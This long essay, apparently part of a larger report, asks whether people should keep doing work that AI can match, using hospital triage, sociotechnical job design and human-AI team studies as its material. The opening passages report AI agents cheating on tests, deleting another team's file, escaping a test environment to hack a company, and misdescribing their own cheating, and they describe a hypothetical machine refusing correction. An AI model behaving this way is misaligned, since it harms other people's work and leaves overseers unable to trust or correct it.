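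None of these tests measures how people would behave in the same scenarios, and some human professionals cut corners too. AISI uses "cheating" without implying intent to deceive, because a model may have misunderstood the rules. But an agent that deletes another team's file does the same damage whatever the explanation. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

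### What would make the safeguard unnecessary

Critics can rightly object that this argument justifies human control only temporarily, but its supporters can accept that. In the option-value example, the option of returning to human control is worth 450 units times the chance that the software is faulty. If keeping that option costs 9 units, the hospital should stop paying for it once the chance of a fault falls below 2%.

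A long record of good conduct would help to show that a system is trustworthy. If it handles 30,000 representative cases without serious misconduct, people can be 95% confident that its rate of serious misconduct in such cases is below 1 in 10,000. However, 30,000 ordinary triage cases would reveal little about how it would behave in a flu outbreak. The record would have to include emergencies, false information and cases in which a shortcut would improve the system's score. Testers would also need to show that the system accepts correction even when it calculates that the correction is mistaken, which Carey's faulty machine fails to do.

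Mathematical proof is unlikely to replace such tests. Neth points out that one can prove a machine will defer by making strong assumptions about how it reasons, but real machines may not satisfy those assumptions, and little can be proved from weaker ones. Test results would also apply only to the version tested. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen belong to the same generation, yet one cheated more than twice as often as the other. A hospital that installed an update would have to reconsider how much it knew about the machine's behavior.

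The system's own account of its conduct should count for little. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Another model may not be a neutral judge, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that AI judges favor models similar to themselves. Developers know their systems best but profit from a favorable verdict. That leaves outside testers, who need full access to the system and must use test questions that its developer hasn't seen. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for that reason. Even when testers have access, the public may not see the evidence, as METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic shows.

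Testers can estimate the chance of a fault, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk patients should bear. A health regulator answerable to the public could set that limit before a hospital dismisses its nurses and gains a financial interest in where the limit is set. If a system stayed within the limit, anyone who still wanted people in control would need a different reason, such as the claim that people should set the system's purposes.

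## The case for keeping work that is good for people to do

A hospital that fully trusted its triage software could still leave some triage to nurses because doing it is good for them. This reason applies even when people are no better than the machine at any task. It comes from a tradition of workplace design that began with a puzzle about productivity in British coal mines.

### Designing the job as well as the machine

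Productivity fell when British mines introduced major new technology in the mid-20th century. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute in London investigated why, and *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool* (Grote, Waefler and colleagues, 2002) summarizes their findings. Under the old system, small groups of miners who could each do several jobs organized their own work and were paid according to the total coal that three shifts hauled from their part of the seam. The new system put miners into larger, specialized groups under a shift deputy and paid them for their own tasks. When something went wrong, they had neither the skills nor the incentive to sort it out with the people doing the next task.

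These studies gave rise to sociotechnical design, which holds that designers should plan the technology and the organization of work together. Its usual criteria for a good job are:

- a whole task, in which the same person plans, does and checks the work;
- discretion over how and when to do it;
- variety;
- the use of skill, with a chance to learn more.

Methods for allocating functions were slow to adopt these criteria. Beevis and Essens, in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Allocation of Functions* (1997), report that a NATO study group had found function allocation to be the weakest class of human engineering techniques. Most of the techniques only covered whether people or machines were better at something. Older, Waterson and Clegg published a critical review of existing methods the same year, and in 2002 they proposed their own. Their method starts with how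 to organize the whole work system, then divides tasks among people, and only then divides them between people and machines.

The Swiss method KOMPASS, which Grote, Ryser and colleagues published in 2000, also makes job quality part of the allocation decision. They object that allocating by cost, or automating whatever is possible, makes people's jobs a by-product. Comparing human and machine performance can even create an impossible job, because if a designer automates a process that people can't control, the person who remains has to supervise that same process.

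The KOMPASS method evaluates a design at three levels. A person must be able to understand, predict and influence the machine. Each person's work should meet criteria such as completeness, variety, planning, contact with others and opportunities to learn. The group should be able to deal with disturbances where they arise, so its members must be able to do one another's jobs. Workers take part in the analysis alongside designers. In *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing*, Černetič and Blatnik extended the method to evaluate a computer system that supports the delivery of parts for electricity meters.

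Part of the argument for KOMPASS is that people solve ill-defined problems well, but only if their jobs keep them competent and motivated. This performance argument fails once machines solve such problems as well as people do. The case for KOMPASS then rests on the assumption that people are capable of self-determination and development, and that their work should give them room for both.

### A triage job redesigned

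Suppose a hospital has automated every triage function except fitting the sensors, and its software matches the nurses exactly. The sociotechnical criteria would change the nurse's job as follows:

| Criterion | Job left over after automation | Redesigned job |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | Fits sensors and sends patients on | Looks after each patient from arrival until a doctor takes over |
| Discretion | Follows prompts in a fixed order | Chooses the questions, sets the urgency level and decides when to consult the software |
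| Variety | Repeats one action all day | Measures, questions, explains and watches the waiting room |
| Use of skill | Learns little after the first week | Compares past decisions with what happened to the patients |
| Handling disturbances | Calls a supervisor when the queue grows | Agrees with the other nurses on who moves where |

The redesign moves functions from the machine back to nurses, which would never happen under the comparison rule. Patients lose nothing when nurses and the machine perform equally well, but the hospital has to pay for more nursing hours.

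In their 1983 nuclear method, Pulliam and colleagues gave the crew some functions that either people or machines could perform well, partly for job satisfaction. They later tested whether all of an operator's functions together made a satisfying job, and sent designs that failed back for revision. If machines matched people on every task, every function that people perform well could be assigned to them for this reason, and designers could build a whole job from such functions.

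Current guidelines for AI pay less attention to the content of jobs than sociotechnical design does. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) compares eight sociotechnical rules of thumb with 44 aspects of AI guidelines drawn from 18 papers. One of the sociotechnical rules is that tasks should make sense to people and be fun. The closest item in the AI guidelines is to minimize frustration, stress and anxiety, but a job with nothing to do could satisfy a guideline against stress. None of the 44 aspects is about giving people whole or varied tasks. The AI guidelines are stronger on fairness to people outside the workplace, such as applicants for a benefit, whom the sociotechnical tradition tended to overlook.

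Herrmann also observes that people may accept some inefficiency in return for a sense of control, and that autonomy can be valuable for its own sake. This supports the redesigned triage job, but it doesn't establish how much inefficiency a hospital should accept.

### What workers want

The largest survey on this question suggests that workers would gladly give up many of their tasks. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, questioned 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they do on computers. In one question, which came close to assuming parity, workers rated from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely) how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely.

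Workers' average willingness to hand over a task to AI was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, even though the survey had first prompted them to think about enjoyment and losing their jobs. Strong feelings were rare, with 7.1% of tasks averaging 4 or more and 6.2% averaging 2 or less. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. Workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was weak (−0.28), so enjoyment explains only a small part of the differences.

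Workers' reasons for favoring automation are harder to apply to a world in which machines match humans on every task. When workers at least moderately favored automating a task, their most common reason, given in 69% of cases, was to free up time for more valuable work, which a machine could also do in that world.

Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively," and reported the answers as the level of human involvement workers "desired." An equal partnership with AI was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and on 47.5% of tasks workers chose more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. These answers reflect what workers thought the AI of early 2025 required, so they are poor evidence of what workers would want from a machine that needed no help.

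When asked how they imagined using AI, 28% of participants expressed worry or another negative feeling. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared for their jobs and 16% felt it lacked human qualities. AI that matched humans on every task would resolve the most common complaint. Only about 5% of all participants raised the complaint about human qualities, which included the wish to keep creative control.

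### What handing over work does to people

Workers may not foresee how they will feel after handing a task over. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three groups. One group could only approve or reject what the AI produced, from the first idea to the final edit. A second devised the idea and outline and left the drafting to the AI, and a third worked with the AI throughout.

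The three groups took about equally long, but those who only approved the AI's work were less satisfied on the second day. They rated the process as less flexible than before, with their score falling from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale, and there was no comparable fall in the other groups. In their essays afterward, they expressed less pride in the story and less sense of partnership with the AI, and one felt "super removed from the content of the story."

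This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The groups' day-to-day changes in satisfaction did not differ significantly, and the result for pride narrowly missed significance after correction for testing ten themes. The approval group's stories were also worse than those of students who worked with the AI throughout, so some students may simply have disliked their stories. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the difference in satisfaction to outlast improvements in AI because people want to exercise judgment and feel ownership. Repeating the experiment with a model that writes as well as the students would be a better test.

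The effects can carry over into later work. Wu, Liu and colleagues published four experiments in 2025 with 3,562 participants, who did one task with or without a chatbot and then a different task alone. When people went from working with AI to working alone, their interest in the work itself fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%, although they felt more in control. A job that alternates between working with AI and working alone could make the human part less rewarding. The experiments were too short to show whether people would get used to switching.

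AI can also affect how connected people feel. *Effects of Employee–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Collaboration on Counterproductive Work Behaviors (CWBs)* describes an experiment in which about 160 people read about working either with AI or independently. The AI group reported more loneliness (2.87 against 2.50), but the difference between groups explained only 2.5% of the variation in loneliness, and participants only imagined the job.

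Other findings are more favorable. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement, partly because employees find the work more meaningful and become more confident in their creativity. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which people found their work more meaningful when they took part in decisions and stayed accountable for the results. *Too much, too little, or just right* reports that an intermediate form of collaboration was best for people's sense of well-being when buying a laptop and using a self-driving car. Overall, how the work is divided seems to matter more than whether AI is involved, and approving finished output is among the least rewarding roles.

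### Is work worth saving?

The philosopher John Danaher thinks people should welcome the end of most paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work gives employers too much power over workers, is increasingly insecure, distributes rewards unfairly, takes over the rest of people's lives and leaves many of them unhappy. He regards these as faults of the whole system, so he doesn't think finding a pleasant employer solves them. The redesigned triage job, for example, would give a nurse more freedom during a shift, but she would still need the hospital's permission to take a month off.

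In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog argue that work offers four benefits besides pay: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. They accept that people can find these elsewhere, but point out that jobs take up so much time that most people have to find them at work. Danaher could reply that without jobs, people would have time to find them elsewhere. An amateur orchestra, for example, already offers excellence, community and some recognition. Contributing to society without a job would be harder, especially if machines also do the work volunteers do now.

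Danaher shares part of this concern. He and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation can create "achievement gaps." They say an achievement requires producing a valuable result through effort and skill, and a scientist who only approves a machine's discovery has done too little for it to count as their achievement. Danaher's preferred remedy is a life with more games and virtual worlds, where people choose their own obstacles, just as running a marathon is an achievement even though a car would be faster.

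A cure for a disease matters in a way that winning a game does not, as critics can point out, but at parity the patient would get the cure from a machine anyway. The scientist would lose the chance to provide it.

### Would a job kept for the worker still contribute?

If a triage nurse recognizes a heart attack and the patient survives, she has helped to save that patient, even if software would have done just as well. If we measure her contribution by what would have happened without her, she made no difference. But the same is true of a nurse today whom the hospital could easily replace with an equally good one, and few people would tell that nurse she contributes nothing.

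It matters more whether the result depends on what she does. If the software is off and she sets the urgency level, her skill helps patients and her mistakes hurt them. If the software silently corrects every mistake, her effort no longer affects anyone's care. If her answer is filed while the hospital uses the software's, she is only practicing. Her work therefore makes the most difference when patients are exposed to her mistakes. At parity, the software would make as many mistakes on its own. But if it could also catch hers, leaving it off would put patients at risk so that her work could affect their care.

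In 1988, the philosopher Jon Elster raised a related problem about a legal right to work. People gain self-respect from a job partly because they believe someone needs what they produce. If the job exists only to give them self-respect, that belief is false. The benefit may disappear once they find out, and hiding the reason from them would be deceptive.

Other benefits of work don't depend on the worker being needed. A nurse can enjoy a difficult diagnosis, the variety of the day and the company of colleagues even if she knows a machine could do the work, just as a climber can enjoy reaching a summit that has a cable car. A job kept solely for the worker's benefit could meet most of the sociotechnical criteria but would lose much of its value as a contribution. It is more likely to remain a contribution if someone else also has a reason to want a person there, such as a patient who prefers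 a human nurse.

### Who bears the cost

The argument weakens quickly once the machine is better. In the emergency department described earlier, nurses seriously harm 60 more patients a year than the better machine would. If 20 nurses share the work, keeping it for their benefit means three more serious injuries a year for each nurse. However much the job means to the nurses, the patients haven't agreed to accept the extra risk, and unconscious patients can't agree to it.

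The hospital could still use the sociotechnical criteria to design good jobs around functions with less at stake. Nurses might explain decisions to patients, keep frightened people company and redesign the waiting room, while the software sets the urgency levels. Those who miss the diagnostic work could practice it on simulated cases.

Even when AI does triage as well as nurses, concern for the nurses' well-being doesn't require a hospital to keep them in that job. If automating triage saved $2 million a year, the hospital could spend the money on shorter hours, education or work the nurses chose themselves, and some of them would probably prefer that. Others would rather keep doing triage, and as long as patients were no worse off, their preference would be a good reason to let them.

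## Does adding a person improve on an equal or better machine?

If nurses want to keep doing triage, a hospital has to know whether that makes patients worse off. Many hospitals would hope that a nurse and a machine together are safer than either alone, which is complementarity in the measured sense, not Jordan's. Whether they are safer together depends on how often they make different mistakes and whether anyone can tell which of them is wrong.

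### When two judges beat one

Suppose a nurse and a machine each decide whether patients need a doctor immediately, and their errors are unrelated. The nurse is right for 90% of patients. The table shows how often each outcome occurs with an equally accurate machine and with a more accurate one.

| | Machine is 90% accurate | Machine is 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 81% | 88.2% |
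| Only the machine is right | 9% | 9.8% |
| Only the nurse is right | 9% | 1.8% |
| Both are wrong | 1% | 0.2% |

When the machine is as accurate as the nurse, the two disagree on 18% of patients, and each is right in half of those cases. A nurse who overruled the machine every time they disagreed would correct 9% of the decisions and make another 9% wrong, so accuracy would stay at 90%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would reach 99%.

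The nurse and the better machine disagree about 11.6% of patients, and the nurse is right in only about 16% of those cases. Knowing perfectly whom to trust would raise accuracy 1.8 percentage points above the machine's own, while always siding with the nurse when they disagree would lower it by 8 points.

Real nurses would do something in between. Suppose the nurse sticks to her own answer in 70% of the disagreements in which she is right and 30% of those in which she is wrong. With the equal machine, she raises the desk's accuracy from 90% to 93.6%. With the better machine, she lowers it from 98% to 96.3%, although she is just as good at judging when to overrule it.

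Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, a paper in the journal Management Science, give a general condition for this. A person who receives the machine's advice does better than the machine alone if:

*chance of ignoring wrong advice ÷ chance of ignoring right advice > odds that the machine is right ÷ odds that the person is right*

The first chance applies when the person would have been right without advice, and the second when the person would have been wrong. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When the person and the machine are equally accurate, the right-hand side is 1, so any ability to tell good advice from bad is enough. For the 98% machine, the right-hand side is 49 ÷ 9, or about 5.4, and the nurse in the example reaches only 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3.

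All of this assumes that the nurse's errors are unrelated to the machine's. If the nurse and the equal machine are wrong about the same 5% of patients instead of the same 1%, they disagree about only 10%, and even perfect knowledge of whom to trust would make them right about only 95%. Their errors overlap when both rely on the same misleading medical record. They overlap less when the nurse has information that the machine lacks, such as the color of a patient's skin, but a hospital could remove that advantage by giving the machine a camera.

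### The average result of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of the evidence. It covers 106 experiments, published from January 2020 to June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, it uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 would mean a loss of 2.3 points.

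| Combination compared with | Experiments included | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two | People were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two | AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but an organization that cared only about the measured result would, on average, have done better using the stronger of the two alone. The meta-analysis has no separate estimate for cases where people and AI performed equally well.

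One set of experiments in the collection shows how much the accuracy of people relative to the AI matters. It used the same interface, source of participants and level of AI accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

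Results also varied by task. Combinations showed a loss when people had to choose among fixed options (−0.27) and a gain when they had to create something, such as text or an image (+0.19). There were only 34 results for creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance. Explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence made no significant difference.

Almost 98% of the variation among the results behind these averages reflected something other than sampling error, and the factors above account for only part of it. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about other arrangements. Many participants were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the AI systems were classifiers that predate today's language models.

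An update has largely answered the objection about old technology. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. But the result closely matches their earlier one, which they obtained by hand.

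### Doctors with a stronger machine

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult written cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. After giving a first answer, 53 of the doctors, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-5, an OpenAI model. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for doctors with AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

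Only one of the doctors' 69 correct first answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. The loss came from good advice they did not use. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctors corrected only 85 of them. To make up for the other 93, they would have had to be right in at least 93 cases that GPT-5 got wrong. Only 69 of their first answers were right, so keeping those would not have been enough to catch up with GPT-5.

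Changing how doctors and AI work together can narrow the gap. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 doctors on the same cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The doctor and the AI each analyzed the case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% if they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% if they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different.

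The doctors therefore came close to the AI's performance but did not exceed it. The trial also revealed an unexpected way for the AI and the doctor to make the same errors. When the AI was given the doctor's answers first, its analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. A hospital that wants a second opinion from an AI should probably get it before showing the AI the doctor's diagnoses.

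Reviews of the medical literature report similar results. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, found that teams rarely achieved full complementarity and that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone, though they describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

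Ezekiel Emanuel and three coauthors drew a stronger conclusion in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argued that once AI is consistently better than doctors, having doctors correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They cited chess, in which computers alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017. The four acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of them have financial interests in medical AI. Still, the experiments support their claim for the kind of diagnosis researchers have tested.

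### Experiments near parity, and some gains

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing people and an AI that perform equally well. In the study, 416 people judged 3,957 items, deciding, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or a chatbot was lying. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human one. That answer was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of items the human answer was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78.0%.

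Shi and colleagues then looked for a rule for choosing between the answers, such as taking the more confident one. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, model, confidence measure and kind of help for the raters. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Confidence was too poor a guide to which answer was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a wrong one only about 73% of the time, and the figure for agreement among the human raters was 64%.

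Giving the raters help from AI made them less useful as a check on Sonnet, because their errors overlapped more with Sonnet's. When they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, they were right in 20.6% of the cases it got wrong, down from 36.7% without help. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they were also right more often when Sonnet was.

The people and the model performed almost equally well partly because Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for AI. The raters were online workers, and specialists might have been better at recognizing which answers to trust. But the experiment confirms that people and a model can perform equally well and make very different mistakes without anyone being able to use the difference to get better results.

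A related experiment with a stronger machine found a small gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The model scored 68.9%, people 49.9% and the combination 69.3%, a gain over the model of about four questions out of 952. On the questions where the model was least confident, people who saw its two likeliest answers scored 38.3%, against 37.7% for the model. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, not by catching errors.

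The clearest gain comes from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), which compared people, a language model, and a team in which a person decided after seeing the model's recommendation. All three had help from a standard planning algorithm. Averaged over three versions of the task, the team scored 0.534 and the better of the other two scored 0.484, an improvement of about 10% that was very unlikely to be due to chance. So teams using current models can beat both of their members, although three versions of one task are a narrow basis for a general rule.

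Forecasting gave the opposite result. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), experts and language models predicted how well new ventures would do. The combined predictions of the best expert and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual outcomes, no better than the model's predictions alone. No other pairing of an expert and a model did better than Gemini alone either. The experts and models made their predictions separately, so the result doesn't show how well they could have done by discussing their predictions.

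### Dividing the cases instead of sharing each one

A hospital could leave some patients to a machine and others to nurses, rather than involve both in every decision. Fügener and colleagues distinguish automation, in which the machine decides alone, from augmentation, in which a person decides with its advice. Automation becomes more useful when people and machines are good at different cases, because each can take the cases that suit them, while augmentation benefits from people being able to tell good advice from bad.

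Fügener and colleagues tested the model on data from a 2019 experiment in which online workers sorted 100 images into ten classes. The AI sorted 77 correctly. They then simulated the best way to divide the work between people and the AI, given enough human time for one person to sort each image. The AI handled the 64 easiest images alone, and one person with AI advice handled each of the next 16. That left enough human time for about four people to sort each of the 20 hardest images without AI. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over having one unaided person sort each image.

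| | AI sorts everything | People sort everything with AI advice | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | +8.9 | +11.7 | +19.5 |
| AI clearly weaker than people | −8.2 | +1.9 | +6.8 |
| AI clearly stronger than people | +25.9 | +21.5 | +25.6 |

In the main analysis, the AI was better on average than a single person, but dividing the images between people and the AI still beat the AI alone by more than 10 points. This large gain comes from a simulation, and is partly due to having several people look at the hardest images. The gain disappeared when the AI was much stronger, because people had an advantage on too few images.

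When a machine matches humans on a task, whether adding a person helps depends on how finely one defines the task. A machine could match nurses at triage on average but be worse with children and better with adults. The hospital would then gain by giving the children to nurses. If the machine matched nurses with every kind of patient, dividing patients between them would not help, and the hospital could gain only by combining the nurse's and the machine's judgments about the same patient.

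Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the work between people and AI in advance, and their average gain (+0.22) could easily be due to chance. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

Fügener and colleagues show that if the people a machine replaces can do other useful work, it is worth automating more cases, including some in which a person would slightly improve accuracy. This argument is strong today, when hospitals are short of nurses, but it would be weaker if machines could do all the other work too.

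### Which arguments for keeping people this affects

The evidence is against having a person review each decision on the assumption that two judges must be better than one. When the machine is stronger, adding a person usually makes the decisions worse than the machine's alone. When the two are equally good, adding a person can help, but organizations can't assume it will, and the burden is on them to show that their reviewers can recognize the machine's mistakes. The same applies to laws that require human oversight to prevent errors. Most tested teams fail Woods's standard that a joint system should outperform both of its members.

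The other arguments for keeping people are that they should set purposes, answer for decisions and have work that is good for them. These arguments don't depend on accuracy, so the experiments neither support nor weaken them.

Acting on these reasons can still reduce accuracy. If the hospital let the nurse in the first example overrule the 98%-accurate machine, about 1,000 more of its 60,000 patients a year would receive a wrong decision. Giving people authority over the software's rules instead of over each patient would avoid most of those additional errors.

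The case for keeping people as a safeguard is stronger than the average results suggest, because most of the experiments measure ordinary accuracy, whereas a safeguard is meant to catch rare faults. Shi and colleagues also found that errors were less correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between two models from different companies (0.60). A person may therefore be a better independent check than a second machine, if they stay alert and keep their skills.

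Such a checker should judge a case before seeing the machine's answer. The opposite order helps a weaker decision-maker. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors made better final diagnoses and plans when they saw the AI's analysis first. A hospital has to decide whether it wants nurses to benefit from the machine or to catch its mistakes, because the same screen may not serve both purposes.

### A study that would settle the question

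No experiment has yet compared an equal machine with a human-machine team on real patients over a long period. Medical Economics reports that liability, regulation and payment rules limit tests of AI working alone in live care. A hospital group that overcame those obstacles could randomly assign patients to one of five arrangements:

- a nurse alone;
- the machine alone;
- a nurse who sees the machine's answer before deciding;
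- a nurse who decides first, with a fixed rule for settling disagreements;
- the machine and a second machine from another developer, with the same kind of rule.

The researchers would first have to establish that nurses and the machine were equally accurate with each of the main groups of patients, not just on average. They would then record wrong urgency levels, serious injuries, time and cost. They would also have to publish in advance how they would compare the results, because otherwise a gain from adding a nurse might only show the value of a second opinion.

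The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90% to 91%, it would need about 13,500 patients in each group. Detecting a fall in serious injuries from 2 to 1.5 per 1,000 would take about 110,000 in each group, or all the patients of nine emergency departments with 60,000 visits a year. If a team with a nurse beat both the machine alone and the two machines, hospitals would have a reason based on accuracy to keep nurses in triage when the machine performs as well as they do. The researchers would have to repeat the study with a machine that outperforms nurses to find out whether that reason still holds.

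## Can people control work they no longer do?

A nurse who catches the triage software's mistakes probably learned how by doing triage. People who set a system's purposes, answer for its decisions or guard against its faults have to be able to tell when something is wrong and act on it. If software does all the triage, the next generation of nurses may never learn to spot its mistakes or respond to them.

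### The warnings of 1951

The report that produced the Fitts list considered a system in which automatic equipment managed air traffic and a human controller took over if it failed. Henneman and colleagues objected that controllers can't make intelligent decisions in an emergency unless they understand the traffic at that moment and have been following it for a short time beforehand. The controller would so have to stay informed through long periods with nothing to do, and they called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping someone alert.

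They also warned that people lose skills they seldom use. A pilot who routinely relied on automatic landing equipment might get worse at landing by hand and would then need special training for emergencies.

Henneman and colleagues proposed reversing the roles, so that machines monitored people. Railroads had long relied on people to keep trains moving and mainly on machines to prevent collisions. Similarly, equipment could stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They thought the controllers' own work should be active and interesting, partly because activity would keep them informed. They admitted that people monitored many industrial systems, such as electrical substations, and wanted researchers to test their doubts about human monitoring in places like power plants and military lookout posts.

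### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why better automation can make the operator's job harder. Her main examples are industrial plants in which a computer controls a continuous process and an operator deals with anything abnormal. The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, but leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. These leftovers may not add up to a sensible job.
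2. Operators must also take over when the automation fails. A practiced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions. One who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct, and can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the last correction.
3. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they have less.
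4. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An emergency doesn't allow them that time.
5. Nobody can watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do the watching. Someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
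6. The plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet the operator has to judge whether its decisions are good.

Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task." An operator can't follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Designers could make the computer decide more slowly, by methods a person can follow, but they might lose some of the performance they installed it for.

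Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a pipe slowly clogs, a controller may keep opening a valve to compensate, so the flow looks normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Early success can be misleading too. Many of the people who monitored the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and there was already concern in 1983 that later operators would lack their skills. In a hospital that automated triage this year, nurses with years of experience would likewise monitor the software. Good results in the first few years would be weak evidence of how well their successors would do.

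Some of these problems disappear if machines match people on every task, because a second machine can take over from the first and doesn't get out of practice. The sixth problem remains, and it affects everyone who has to judge the machine, including people who will never take over from it. The better triage software in the earlier examples seriously harms 2 patients in 1,000. A nurse who reviewed 100 of its decisions in a shift would see a harmful one about once every five shifts. If the software became ten times safer, she would see one about once every 50 shifts and have even less practice at recognizing it.

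### What happens when automation fails

In 2014, four researchers combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely this ranking matched people's results. A score of +1 means more automation always went with better results, and −1 means it always went with worse ones.

The average performance score was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves. People also tended to be less aware of what was going on when more of the task was automated (−0.29). The loss after a breakdown seemed greatest when the machine had chosen the action as well as analyzed the information (−0.90), but that score comes from only two experiments.

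These scores show the direction of the effect but not its size, and most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the same trade-off among nuclear operators, and they doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex system. That is a good reason not to choose a degree of automation from a chart. But it doesn't show that experienced staff would take over well, so a hospital would have to test its own staff.

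### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Doctors who use AI to find growths in the colon still examine some patients without it, so researchers can measure whether the doctors' own skill changes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The figures here come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations without AI, from the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

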